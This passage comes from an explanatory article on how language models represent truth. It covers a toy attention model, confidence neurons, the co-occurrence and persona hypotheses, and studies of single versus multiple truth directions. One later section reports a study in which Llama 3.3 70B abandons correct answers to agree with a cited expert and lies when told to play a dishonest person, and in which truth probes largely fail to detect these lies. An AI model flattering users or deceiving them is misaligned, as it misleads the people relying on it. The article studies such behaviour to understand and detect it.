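$$\tilde e_x = e_x - e_{g(x)}, \qquad \tilde e_y = e_y - e_{g^{-1}(y)} .$$

The embeddings of a subject and its correct answer are then exact opposites, so they sum to zero before the head applies any weights, while the embeddings of a false pair do not. The model with 512 subjects showed a weaker version of this, in which subjects and their answers had opposite signs along the direction of greatest variation. These models produce a length difference with different weights, so the value matrix derived above is one of several solutions.

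### A sharper prediction after a true statement

The difference in length also changes the prediction of the last token. At the second subject, the head averages over three tokens, and $x'$ contributes the score of its own stored answer, $g(x')$. Theorem 1 of Ravfogel and colleagues compares this score with the highest wrong one. After a true first statement, the decoding margin is

$$\frac{\min(\beta_1,\beta_2)}{3\,\lVert v_{\text{true}}\rVert},$$

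where $v_{\text{true}}$ is now the vector at the second subject. The theorem replaces the length by an upper bound, so its guarantee is somewhat weaker. After a false first statement, the margin is exactly zero.

It is zero because the head attends to both subjects equally. In "France Rome Italy", "France" raises the score of "Paris" by as much as "Italy" raises that of "Rome", but the earlier "Rome" lowers its own score. The theorem excludes this coincidence by assuming that the false answer does not belong to the second subject, as in "France Madrid Italy", where "Paris" and "Rome" tie for the highest score. After a true statement such as "France Paris", the negative term from "Paris" cancels the score it received from "France", so "Rome" alone has the highest score.

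The table gives the numbers for 20 subjects when all four coefficients are 3 and the position terms cancel.

| At the second subject | After a true statement | After a false statement |
|---|---|---|
| Squared length before normalisation | 2 | 6 |
| Score of the second subject's stored answer | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Score of the first subject's stored answer | 0 | 0.41 |
| Probability of the second subject's stored answer | 94% | 35% |
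| Probability of the first subject's stored answer | 0.2% | 35% |
| Probability of all other tokens together | 6% | 31% |

The tie and the greater length both reduce confidence. If the false vector were as long as the true one, the two tied answers would have a combined probability of 97 per cent, leaving 3 per cent for everything else. The greater length raises this remainder to 31 per cent because it acts like a higher softmax temperature, bringing all probabilities closer together.

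The resulting prediction is better but far from ideal. After a false statement the second answer is random, so the best prediction would give each of the 20 answers a probability of 5 per cent. In the model trained by Ravfogel and colleagues, the distribution after a false statement was also flatter, but smaller peaks remained at both stored answers.

A linear probe for truth can read the length difference at this position too. With these coefficients, the coordinate along $p_3$ is 0.71 after a true statement and 0.41 after a false one. The probe's success and the change in confidence therefore have the same cause, and the probe can succeed even though no later component uses the direction it reads.

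### Confidence neurons in larger models

Larger language models also adjust their confidence through the length of a vector. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied entropy neurons, also called confidence neurons, which are neurons in the last MLP that have large output weights but hardly affect any logit directly.

The residual stream in GPT-2 Small has 768 dimensions, and the unembedding matrix maps about a dozen of them to almost zero. Confidence neurons write almost entirely into these dimensions. This lengthens the residual vector, so the final normalisation divides it by a larger number and all the logits shrink, while the order of the tokens stays the same. If the vector doubles in length, a lead of 4 between two logits becomes a lead of 2, and the odds fall from about 55 to 1 to about 7 to 1.

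To test this, Stolfo and colleagues fixed individual neurons at their average activation, once with the normalisation factor free to change and once with it held constant. Holding the factor constant made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for six confidence neurons it removed much of the effect of fixing them, and in some cases nearly all of it. They found confidence neurons in several model families, in models as large as Llama 2 7B.

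The toy model works partly in the same way. A false statement leaves behind four terms. The two on the input axes have no direct effect on any score, like the output of a confidence neuron, but the other two change scores directly, which confidence neurons mostly don't do. The extra length also comes from an attention head instead of an MLP, and it appears only when the text contradicts a stored fact, whereas confidence neurons respond to uncertainty more generally. One confidence neuron in GPT-2 Small becomes active in repeated text, where the next token is usually easy to predict. When Stolfo and colleagues kept its activation from rising above its earlier average, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70 per cent. This neuron slightly worsens correct predictions but limits the loss when the model is confidently wrong.

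Without normalisation, this mechanism stops working. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, replaced division by each vector's standard deviation in GPT-2 models with division by a constant, then fine-tuned the models. The loss rose by only 0.03 to 0.10 on a filtered test set. In GPT-2 Medium, however, fixing the three strongest confidence neurons at their averages no longer affected the loss, and the model became overconfident, with the average entropy of its predictions falling from 2.86 to 2.53. Baroni and colleagues think this fall is too large to come from the confidence neurons alone.

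A closer parallel to the toy task is a prompt that contradicts a stored fact and then asks for it, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) fixed 12 confidence neurons in the language model Phi-1.5 at their average values. The model then switched to the answer in the text on 0.4 per cent of the prompts it had answered from memory, compared with 0.2 per cent when random neurons were fixed instead. On prompts where it had given some third answer, it switched 2.5 per cent of the time, compared with 0.3 per cent for random neurons. So these neurons hold back copying from the text, but they affect few of the answers. They also suppress the false answer, whereas the toy model becomes less confident about the next fact.

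Mechanisms other than confidence neurons can also change a model's confidence. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared models before and after the further training that turns them into assistants. The confidence neurons were largely the same in both, so they could not explain the difference in confidence.

### What the model leaves out

The toy model has only one relation, so each subject has a single answer to cancel. Suppose instead that there are several relations and the head copies every answer about France and every capital, as in the attention-only construction of Nichani and colleagues. With 50 relations and 50 capitals, "Paris" cancels just one unit of a large sum. So if all the coefficients are 1, "The capital of France is Paris" gives a reading of 0.277 and "The capital of France is Rome" gives 0.273. This gap is less than a twentieth of the one in the worked example,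 and any interference could hide it.

An MLP can solve this problem by selecting the right answer before the model compares it with the answer in the text. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) develops a theory of a one-layer transformer in which a subject's embedding contains the answer to each of its relations as a separate, linearly readable part. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) describes a model of this kind in which a small MLP uses the relation to select among these parts. If the MLP passes on only "Paris", the cancellation can be as complete as in the toy model. But because the selection has to come before the comparison, it would probably require a second layer or have to happen at an earlier token.

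The toy model also assumes that every answer belongs to exactly one subject, but many people speak French, so no single subject could cancel against "French". In that case $\alpha_2$ could be zero, and the subject's negative term would remain even in a true statement. However, the scores can still cancel. With the other three coefficients at 1, the readings at the answer token are 0.67 for true statements and 0.60 for false ones, a gap about half the original size.

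The toy model cannot infer one fact from another. Even if it has stored that A is in B and that B is in C, it can recognise that A is in C only if it has stored that fact separately. Likewise, it cannot use the fact that someone is alive to reject the statement that the same person is dead. Its false statements are also unusually easy to generate, because any answer can replace any other. In real text, a false capital is usually another city, and common misconceptions occur far more often than random errors. Since the model relies on frequency, it would treat a misconception as true if it were more common than the correct answer.

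## Why would training produce a truth direction?

A language model's training data doesn't label statements as true or false, and training rewards only accurate prediction of the next token. Ravfogel and colleagues propose that a model would still keep track of truth because, in ordinary text, true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. They call this the truth co-occurrence hypothesis. For example, a page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to also call the Earth flat, so a model that represents the first claim as false can better predict the second.

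### The gain from tracking truth

In the four-token task, both answers are correct with probability $\rho$, and otherwise both are random. Suppose a model that has memorised all $N$ correct answers must predict the last token. If it does not use the first pair, its best prediction gives the stored answer a probability of about $\rho$ and spreads the remaining $1-\rho$ evenly over all the answers. If it can distinguish true sequences from false ones, it can give the stored answer a probability of 1 in true sequences and spread its probability evenly over all the answers in false ones.

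For large $N$, this knowledge lowers the loss in a true sequence from $\log_2(1/\rho)$ bits to zero. In a false sequence, it lowers the loss from $\log_2\big(N/(1-\rho)\big)$ to $\log_2 N$. The average saving is

$$\rho\log_2\frac1\rho + (1-\rho)\log_2\frac1{1-\rho} = H_2(\rho),$$

the binary entropy of the share of true sequences. It is 1 bit at $\rho = 0.5$, 0.72 bits at 0.8 and 0.08 bits at 0.99. At 0.99, most of the gain comes from the rare false sequences, each of which saves 6.6 bits.

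The model can achieve this gain only if the first pair shows whether the sequence is true. It nearly always does in the synthetic task, but in ordinary text the truth of one statement is much weaker evidence about whether the next is true.

### How often false statements occur together

Ravfogel and colleagues checked whether false events occur together in a corpus that labels whether each event mentioned in a document happened. They kept the 71,274 mentions whose labels were certain, from 2,913 documents, and 2.09 per cent of these were labelled "false". Two events from the same document were both false with probability 0.0009, about twice the 0.00044 expected by chance. The variance between documents in the share of false events was also 23 per cent above the chance level.

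The clustering is statistically clear, but it has little to do with false claims. The labels come from *MAVEN-FACT* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024), whose annotators judged each event from the text alone. A "false" event is therefore one that the text describes as not having happened, even in an accurate sentence such as "The storm did not reach the coast." Ravfogel and colleagues describe the documents as news articles, but Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *MAVEN*, took them from the introductions of English Wikipedia articles about events, a third of them military conflicts. The check therefore shows that events described as not having happened cluster in an encyclopedia, which is weak evidence about falsehoods on the web.

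The effect is also small. Knowing that one event is false raises the chance that another is false from 2.1 to 4.3 per cent. On average, one event's label provides about 0.0003 of a possible 0.15 bits of information about another's. A long page could supply more evidence, but the synthetic task gives the model a far stronger signal than this corpus does.

### Facts first, truth later

Ravfogel and colleagues used synthetic runs to test whether training produces a truth direction when the co-occurrence is strong. The main runs used the fully trained model from the previous section, whose 512 subjects and 512 answers share 256 dimensions, so the tokens were in superposition. They made 99 per cent of the sequences true and repeated the run from five random starts. At intervals they fitted linear probes on a balanced set of true and false sequences.

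The model memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches of 128 sequences. It then predicted the stored answer with a probability near 1 in both true and false sequences. Truth abruptly became linearly readable only after about 7,500 batches. At roughly the same time, the model began to lower the probability of the stored answer in false sequences, which reduces the loss.

Much of the delay probably comes from the difference in size between the two gains. Memorising a fact saves up to $\log_2 512 = 9$ bits per prediction, while tracking truth saves 0.08 bits on average. In the first 1,000 batches each subject appears about 500 times, but only about 1,280 sequences are false. The model also has to store a fact before it can compare an answer with it.

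A larger share of true sequences delayed the truth signal further. The signal still emerged at $\rho = 0.999$, where the gain is only 0.011 bits, but not when every sequence was true. No theory yet predicts the timing. The signal at the second subject appeared across the tested widths and numbers of facts, except in some models with 32 dimensions. In four of five runs with three layers, the model computed truth at the first answer and then copied it to the second subject.

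### How gradient descent builds the cancellation

Theorem 3 of Ravfogel and colleagues derives the cancelling weights from gradient descent. It uses the toy model with separate axes, but without the position vectors. The value-output matrix $W$ starts at zero and changes in three large steps:

1. A step on the loss for the first answer stores the facts, so that $We_x \approx u_{g(x)}$.
2. Another step on the same loss makes $W$ subtract the subject. The vector at the subject is now about $e_x + u_{g(x)}$, and normalisation fixes its length. The only way to raise the answer's score is to turn the vector towards $u_{g(x)}$. Removing the part of $u_{g(x)}$ that points along the current vector leaves

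$$u_{g(x)} - \tfrac12\big(e_x + u_{g(x)}\big) = \tfrac12\big(u_{g(x)} - e_x\big).$$

3. A step on the loss for the second answer creates the cancellation. At the second subject, the head still brings in $-e_x$ and $u_{g(x)}$ from the first subject. They lengthen the vector, so normalisation shrinks the score of the right answer. In a true sequence, the first answer always accompanies its subject, and the update makes that answer contribute the opposite terms, $e_x$ and $-u_{g(x)}$.

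The contributions of false sequences average out, leaving entries of order $1/N$. The theorem therefore holds even when every sequence is true and tracking truth has no benefit. In this model, the truth signal is a by-product of removing clutter left by the first pair, so the theorem does not by itself support the co-occurrence hypothesis.

Ordinary training of the toy model with 20 subjects built the matrix in a similar order, with the stored facts first and the term that adds an answer's subject last. With attention fixed, the truth signal also appeared when all training sequences were true, as the theorem predicts.

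The fully trained model behaved differently because it could also learn where to attend. If every sequence is true, the first pair doesn't help predict the second answer, and the model can remove the clutter by ignoring that pair. Ravfogel and colleagues calculated the gradient for a simplified version and found that it moves attention to the second subject. Their trained model did learn to attend there when $\rho = 1$. The calculation does not explain why a few false sequences prevent this. A plausible reason is that they make the first pair useful for predicting the second answer. In that case, co-occurrence matters because it keeps the model attending to the first pair.

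### Sentences and models with an MLP

To move closer to language, Ravfogel and colleagues used CounterFact, a collection of simple factual sentences about, for example, where a person works. They made false versions by swapping in another answer to the same relation, then joined sentences in pairs that were both true or both false. They trained small transformers on these pairs, one relation at a time. Each layer had two heads and an MLP.

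As before, the models first memorised the facts, then came to represent truth linearly and became less certain after false sentences. For the relation between people and their workplaces, the final layer separated true from false almost perfectly. In the one-layer model, the probe's accuracy rose, fell and rose again. Memorisation took about the same time across relations and model sizes, but the speed at which the models became less certain after false sentences varied much more. These runs show that an MLP does not prevent the effect. The researchers built the required co-occurrence into the pairs, so the runs do not test whether natural text has it.

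The phases are less distinct in a large model trained on ordinary text. Ravfogel and colleagues tested saved versions of Pythia-6.9B on groups of four statements. They measured how often the model completed the last statement correctly, how well a linear probe could detect whether the preceding statements were true, and how much false context increased the entropy of the prediction.

| Training step | Correct completions | Probe AUC | Extra entropy after false context |
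|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| 40,000 | 73% | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| 80,000 | 82% | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 | 0.52 |

Here the truth signal grows while the model is still learning facts. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest this is because a real model encounters new facts throughout training.

A model's use of truth also doesn't have to improve steadily. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed saved versions of the OLMo 3 models some obviously true and obviously false claims, then asked about claims whose truth is surprising, such as the correct claim that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there. During training, the models repeatedly switched between judging claims by whether they were true and by whether they sounded true, although their scores on common benchmarks stayed stable. Wen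 and colleagues think that general and shallow mechanisms compete for limited capacity. They measured the models' answers, so a truth direction might persist through these switches while its influence on the output changes.

### False context and steering in Llama-3-8B

If a model has learned from its training text that false statements tend to appear together, false sentences should lower the probability it assigns to a correct answer that follows them. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this in the language model Llama-3-8B with 128 sets of CounterFact sentences about the languages people speak. The probability of the right answer was 4.55 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones.

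They then tried to reverse the effect by steering. At layer 11, they added the difference between the mean activation vectors of true and false sentences, multiplied by three. This tended to raise the probability of the right answer, even after false sentences. The direction can therefore influence the output, although the experiment covers only one relation. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that directions specific to one domain steer better than general ones, so steering that works for languages may not work for other facts.

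The drop in probability fits the hypothesis, but a model that simply continues a pattern of wrong answers would produce the same drop. Such a model might have learned to do this from text that has nothing to do with truth. The test also does not show what in the training data caused the behaviour.

### The persona explanation

*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) offers a rival explanation based on who wrote the text. It suggests that truthful sources share recognisable features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. A model can group these sources into a truthful persona, infer from the context whether that persona is writing, and answer accordingly.

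Their first piece of evidence is that the question alone partly predicts whether the answer will be truthful. They gave Alpaca, an instruction-tuned model, questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. A linear probe on the question's activations reached an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) of about 65 per cent, above random guessing. The model has not yet produced an answer to compare with a stored fact, so the probe must use something else, such as the question's style or a false assumption in it.

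Joshi and colleagues also fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful answers to some of the questions. On other, factually unrelated questions, the share of answers that an automatic judge rated truthful rose from 39 to 74 per cent. Fine-tuning on untruthful answers lowered it to 10 per cent, and training on ordinary question-answer pairs did not raise it. They take this as a sign that fine-tuning selects a persona the model already represents. They acknowledge that the model could have learned a shortcut, since "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA.

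In a further experiment, they trained four-layer transformers on equations from invented authors, each named by a token. Each operator had a correct and an incorrect meaning, such as addition and subtraction. In one dataset, two authors were usually right about every operator and two were usually wrong. In another, each author was right about a different set of operators. Probes for whether the model would answer correctly transferred better to new operators in the first dataset, because this transfer depended on authors being consistently truthful or untruthful across operators.

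The explanations overlap, and Ravfogel and colleagues present co-occurrence as a simple way to quantify the persona explanation. They differ in what the model needs in order to detect truth. The synthetic four-token sequences contain no author or style, so the model can judge the first answer only against what it has memorised. The sentences in the Llama test came from one dataset and differed in their answers, so style is an unlikely cause of the drop in probability. The model could still identify a persona by its agreement with known facts, so this result counts only against a purely stylistic version of the persona explanation.

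The way a truth probe's scores change during a conversation fits the persona account better than the idea that the model keeps a single running estimate of how truthful the text is. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a factuality probe to Gemma 3 27B, a chat model. They then replayed a conversation in which the model makes spiritual claims about chakras and ends by describing itself as a god. On questions about that topic, the probe came to score false answers as more factual than true ones, while its scores on general science questions changed little. In a scripted argument over whether the model was conscious, scores on that subject switched back and forth as the model changed sides.

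If the model kept a single truth estimate for the whole text, the science questions should have shifted too. Lampinen and colleagues interpret the changes as role play, and the much smaller changes after science-fiction stories support this. But their evidence comes from only a few conversations, and the co-occurrence hypothesis could also fit if the model tracks truth separately for each topic.

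Results on negation, however, give some support to the comparison mechanism. *Represented but misread* (2026) applied probes trained on simple statements about cities and countries to negated ones. In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, before any assistant training, the probes separated true from false with the wrong sign. They seemed to track whether the city and the country belonged together and to ignore the "not". A probe would then classify the true statement "Rome is not in France" as false because Rome and France do not match. Supervised fine-tuning corrected the sign in both models. A layer that compares an answer with a stored association would be expected to ignore negation, although other mechanisms could also learn the match.

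### When false answers are consistent

The synthetic task makes false answers random, but many real falsehoods are consistent. Suppose each subject has one correct answer and one popular misconception, and every sequence uses either only correct answers or only misconceptions. A model that does not track which kind the sequence uses has a loss of $H_2(\rho)$ on the last answer, and one that does has a loss of zero. The gain is the same as before, but the model now only has to distinguish two systems of answers. Nothing in this task except their frequencies marks either system as the true one.

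Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether training makes correct answers more probable than errors in such cases. Each mathematical problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with an error. Krestnikov then compared the probability of the correct solution with the total probability of all the errors the generator could produce, so a model that merely copied the frequencies would give the correct solution 50 per cent. A model with 86 million parameters gave it 59 per cent when the errors were random and 49 per cent when they followed one consistent rule. Models with up to 3 billion parameters showed a similar contrast. With one other kind of consistent error, however, the correct solution received 56 per cent.

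Frequency had a much larger effect. The model preferred the error in 72 per cent of pairs when consistent errors made up 60 per cent of the data, and in 90 per cent of pairs when they made up 80 per cent. Krestnikov measured only the models' predictions, so these results don't show whether a truth direction formed.

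## Do large models have one truth direction or several?

We can derive the truth direction in the four-token model from its weights, but in a large model researchers have to estimate it by fitting a probe to labelled statements. The result may depend on which statements they choose. A probe fitted to sentences about cities might detect truth in general or only something specific to cities. Researchers usually check this by testing transfer: they apply the probe to another kind of statement and see whether it still separates true from false.

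### The case for one direction

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) makes the best-known case for a single direction. It studies three versions of Llama 2, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, using datasets of short, uncontroversial statements. Each dataset has a fixed template, which gives statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" or "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". Other datasets give the meanings of Spanish words, add "not" to statements, or join two statements with "and" or "or".

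To decide where to read activations, they asked a model to label "The city of Chicago is in Canada" as true or false. They then replaced "Chicago" with "Toronto", which makes the statement true, and copied activation vectors one at a time from the second run into the first. The answer changed when they copied vectors at the city name, the end of the statement or the end of the prompt. They chose the full stop at the end of the statement, where the model has processed the whole claim but has not yet produced an answer.

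Probes transferred well between datasets in the two larger models. Those trained only on numerical comparisons labelled more than 95 per cent of the Spanish translations correctly, although the two datasets have little in common apart from truth.

A probe might also succeed by detecting how probable a text is. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the correlation between truth and log probability was 0.95 for the Spanish translations. It was −0.89 for the negated translations, because after "The city of Paris is not in", a model still gives "France" the highest probability of any country. Marks and Tegmark therefore trained other probes on non-factual text that ended in either the most likely token or the 100th most likely. These probes did worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be improbable, so probability cannot explain the truth probes' success.

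They also shifted the activation vectors of statements about Spanish translations along directions learned from city statements and their negations. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model labels false statements "true" as confidently as it labels true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference between the mean vectors of true and false statements scored 0.85, but the direction from logistic regression scored only 0.33. This is likely because the difference in means estimates the representation direction, while logistic regression finds a probe direction.

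This is good evidence that the model uses something shared by cities and translations, but it need not be truth. The difference in means from the non-factual text scored 0.70, even though it classified statements poorly. Marks and Tegmark could not fully explain this result, but suggested it might be due to the strong link between truth and probability in the translations.

Marks and Tegmark found that whether different kinds of statements share a truth direction depends on the model and the layer. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the directions separating true from false statements were opposite for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements, while in the largest model they were the same. For statements about cities and their negations, the directions were opposite in early layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, then at right angles, and finally the same. Marks and Tegmark concluded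 that larger models, and perhaps later layers, represent more abstract properties. An earlier layer might represent only that "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated.

### The objection from negation

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) had raised the problem of negation a few months earlier in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They trained small neural networks as probes on activations from LLaMA 30B, using true and false statements about animals, cities, companies and other topics. The probes were right 81 to 83 per cent of the time on scientific facts, which were not in the training data, but only 37 to 41 per cent of the time on negated scientific facts, which is worse than guessing. Adding the un-negated scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to between 53 and 60 per cent.

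Levinstein and Herrmann inferred that the probes had learned a property that coincides with truth only in the training data. They argued that more data would not remove the problem. Researchers can label a statement reliably only if its truth is easy to establish, so the true statements in a training set are usually also verifiable, commonly believed and found in textbooks. A probe for "true and commonly believed" would pass the same tests as a probe for truth. Marks and Tegmark acknowledged that their data could not separate these properties either.

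One proposed remedy is contrast-consistent search, which needs no labels. It looks for a direction that separates statements from their negations. In Levinstein and Herrmann's tests, its accuracy was only 50 to 57 per cent. The probes had usually learned to detect the word "not", which also separates every such pair.

### A plane with four corners

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure on negated statements with a second direction. Let $\tau$ be $+1$ for a true statement and $-1$ for a false one, and let $p$ be $+1$ for an affirmed statement and $-1$ for a negated one. They approximate the activation vector as

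$$h \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P ,$$

where $\mu$ is the mean vector of the dataset, with separate means for affirmed and negated statements. The general truth direction $t_G$ always points from false to true. The polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ points from false to true for affirmed statements and from true to false for negated ones. The coordinates along the two directions are $\tau$ and $\tau p$, which gives four points:

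| Statement | Truth $\tau$ | Polarity $p$ | Point $(\tau,\ \tau p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | (1, 1) |
| Paris is in Italy | −1 | +1 | (−1, −1) |
| Paris is not in Italy | +1 | −1 | (1, −1) |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | (−1, 1) |

The coordinate along $t_P$ is $+1$ for both statements that pair Paris with France and $-1$ for both that pair it with Italy. So for simple facts like these, $t_P$ shows whether the city and the country match, regardless of what the sentence asserts. This resembles the "close association" that Marks and Tegmark suspected in earlier layers, and is also what the cancellation in the one-layer model detects.

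To get from a match to truth, the model has to take the "not" into account. A linear combination of match and polarity can't do this, because its average is the same for true and false statements, as in the one-layer model before normalisation. The model therefore needs a non-linear step to compute $t_G$, which may be why $t_G$ becomes prominent later than $t_P$.

The equation also predicts what happens to a probe trained only on affirmed statements. Their mean difference points along $t_G + t_P$. If $t_G$ and $t_P$ are at right angles and have lengths $g$ and $q$, the readings along this direction are

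$$\pm(g^2+q^2)\ \text{ for affirmed statements and }\ \pm(g^2-q^2)\ \text{ for negated ones,}$$

with the plus sign for true statements. The probe works on negated statements if $g$ is larger than $q$, fails completely if they are equal, and gives inverted answers if $q$ is larger. A general direction may therefore exist even when transfer fails.

Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, found the inverted case in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. A direction fitted to affirmed facts had an AUC of 0.98 on other affirmed facts but 0.08 on negated ones, where it usually ranked false statements above true ones. The general direction reached 0.95 on the negated facts. The truth directions for affirmed and negated statements had a cosine similarity of −0.415. If the two are equally long, this cosine equals $(g^2-q^2)/(g^2+q^2)$, so $q^2$ is about 2.4 times $g^2$.

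Bürger and colleagues worked mainly with layer 12 of Llama 3 8B Instruct and statements on six topics. They averaged the activations of true and false statements within each dataset, which left mostly truth-related differences. Two principal components explained over 60 per cent of the remaining variance, and their cosine similarities with $t_G$ and $t_P$ were 0.87 and 0.93. Adding statements with "and" or "or" did not produce a third large component. True and false numerical comparisons separated along $t_G$ but not $t_P$. This fits the interpretation that $t_P$ reflects whether a statement matches a stored association, since "fifty-one" and "sixty-two" have no such association.

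A classifier built on $t_G$ labelled 94 per cent of statements on new topics correctly, about the same as ordinary logistic regression. It had a larger advantage on replies that the model wrote in role-play scenarios, such as an estate agent selling a house with termites. It scored 95 per cent on 104 replies that were clearly honest or clearly lies, compared with 79 per cent for logistic regression. But it scored only 75 per cent on statements joined by "and" or "or".

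Some of what correlates with truth lies outside the plane. When Bürger and colleagues removed both directions from the activations, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but a probe retrained on affirmed and negated statements no longer transferred. They took this as a sign of additional topic-specific features.

### Layer, task and instructions

The plane also looks different from one layer to the next. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. From layer 4 onwards, probes for simple statements about cities were nearly perfect on other statements of the same kind. On negated statements, their AUC was close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, and they transferred well only from the middle layers on.

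At layer 7, $t_P$ explained about 38 per cent of the truth-related variance and $t_G$ about 10 per cent. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about a third. By layer 16, $t_G$ explained more and $t_P$ less. These shares are roughly proportional to $q^2$ and $g^2$, so the formula above predicts inverted readings in the early layers and correct ones later. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional plane reflects a transitional stage of the computation and is not a universal property of truth in language models.

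Harder tasks limit transfer at any layer. One task contained statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on this task had an AUC of 0.82, but one trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on it. The truth signal weakened once a list had three cities, probably because the model can check two cities individually without counting. Transfer was also limited in arithmetic. At layer 25, a probe for sums with one operation had an average AUC of 0.96 on simple factual statements, so the two tasks share a direction, but the probe did much worse on sums with two or three operations.

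The failures on hard tasks are difficult to interpret because Poulis and colleagues did not measure the models' own answers. If a model cannot count the German cities, it may have no accurate judgement for a probe to read. An AUC of 0.82 shows that the activations contain some information about the right answer. But harder statements are also longer, and the probe could be using another property that correlates with the label.

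Adding an instruction to the prompt also changes the truth direction. In one test, the question "Is the following correct?" came before the statement and the word "Answer:" came after it. The probe directions for simple facts were then almost at right angles to those found without the instruction, and in some layers probes trained on one format worked much less well on the other. Different wordings of the instruction gave similar directions.

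Part of the change may come from reading the activations where the model is about to reply. When Poulis and colleagues kept the question but left out "Answer:", the direction stayed close to the original. When they kept "Answer:" but replaced the question with random words, the direction moved, although less than with a real instruction. Instructions also improved some transfers. A probe for sums with two operations transferred only weakly to simple facts without instructions, but reached an average AUC of 0.96 with them.

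### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

According to *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026), Orgad and colleagues concluded in 2025 that models have several notions of truth, because their probes transferred between similar tasks but not between dissimilar ones. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues argue that failed transfer does not settle the question. They propose that a model has truth directions of every degree of generality, from those that work in all domains to those that work in only one.

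Their main tests used layer 33 of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and five kinds of truth:

- definitional, such as "A triangle has three sides";
- empirical, such as the boiling point of water;
- logical, such as a valid inference;
- fictional, such as who carried the ring in *The Lord of the Rings*;
- ethical, such as whether an action is wrong.

A probe trained on any one of these transferred well to the others. For example, a probe trained on definitions had an AUC of 0.99 on empirical facts.

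The same probes failed on two kinds of lying. To collect sycophantic lies, the researchers first asked the model science and mathematics questions without any context, then repeated each question with a biography of an expert who favoured a particular answer. They counted a response as a sycophantic lie if the model gave up its original answer to agree with the expert. The comparison cases used the same question and biography, but the expert favoured the model's original answer. Probes for the five kinds of truth separated the lies from the comparison cases with an AUC of only about 0.55. The result was much the same when the researchers kept only questions the model had originally answered correctly, so that every lie was also a false answer.

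The other set began with an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person. True statements in this set counted as lies, because the user expects false ones. A probe that measured only factual truth would have an AUC near 0 here. The probes scored about 0.55, so the instruction must have changed what they measured. A probe trained on this set had an AUC of about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth, so it partly swapped true and false.

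A single probe trained on all domains together did about as well in each domain as that domain's best probe. Ying and colleagues conclude that general directions exist and that training on one domain fails to find them. They tested the joint probe on new examples from domains it was trained on, so its success does not show that it would detect a new kind of lie.

It is also unclear what the joint probe measures. It must give true statements high scores in ordinary prompts and low scores when the model is pretending to be dishonest, so it has to combine factual truth with context, as $t_G$ combines a match with negation. The model may compute and use this combination itself, but combinations can also be linearly readable by accident, as in the random MLPs of Hänni and colleagues.

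### Comparing directions by their readings

Ying and colleagues show that a low cosine similarity between two truth probes is unreliable evidence that a model represents truth separately in each domain, though researchers have often treated it as such evidence. Almost all the variation in their data lies in a small part of the space. The main text puts the effective dimensionality below 100 out of 8,192, and an appendix puts it below 200. Two probes can therefore differ greatly in the remaining dimensions with no noticeable effect on their readings.

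They therefore weight the cosine by the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the activations in the test domain:

$$\cos_\Sigma(b_A,b_B)=\frac{b_A^\top\Sigma\, b_B}{\sqrt{b_A^\top\Sigma\, b_A}\,\sqrt{b_B^\top\Sigma\, b_B}} .$$

The numerator is the covariance between the two probes' readings, and the denominator is the product of their standard deviations. The weighted cosine is therefore the correlation between the readings on the test texts.

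For example, the probe directions $(1, 10)$ and $(1, -10)$ have an ordinary cosine similarity of −0.98, so they seem almost opposite. But if the activations have a standard deviation of 1 along the first axis and 0.01 along the second, with no correlation between the axes, the weighted cosine is $0.99/1.01 = 0.98$. The two probes then rank texts almost identically.

In a linear fit across pairs of domains, the weighted cosine explained 98 per cent of the variation in transfer AUC, compared with 56 per cent for the ordinary cosine. In simulations with five data distributions, the weighted cosine explained at least 95 per cent, while the ordinary cosine explained between 1 and 55 per cent.

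This result is partly expected, because one of the two probes was trained on the test domain and separates it almost perfectly, so another probe whose readings agree with it must also do well. Training that probe requires labels from the test domain, so the measure cannot predict performance on a kind of lie for which nobody has examples. It is mainly useful for correcting earlier arguments based on geometry. For instance, the near-right angles that Poulis and colleagues measured between probes with and without instructions are weaker evidence of separate directions than the failed transfers in the same study.

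### Removing directions one at a time

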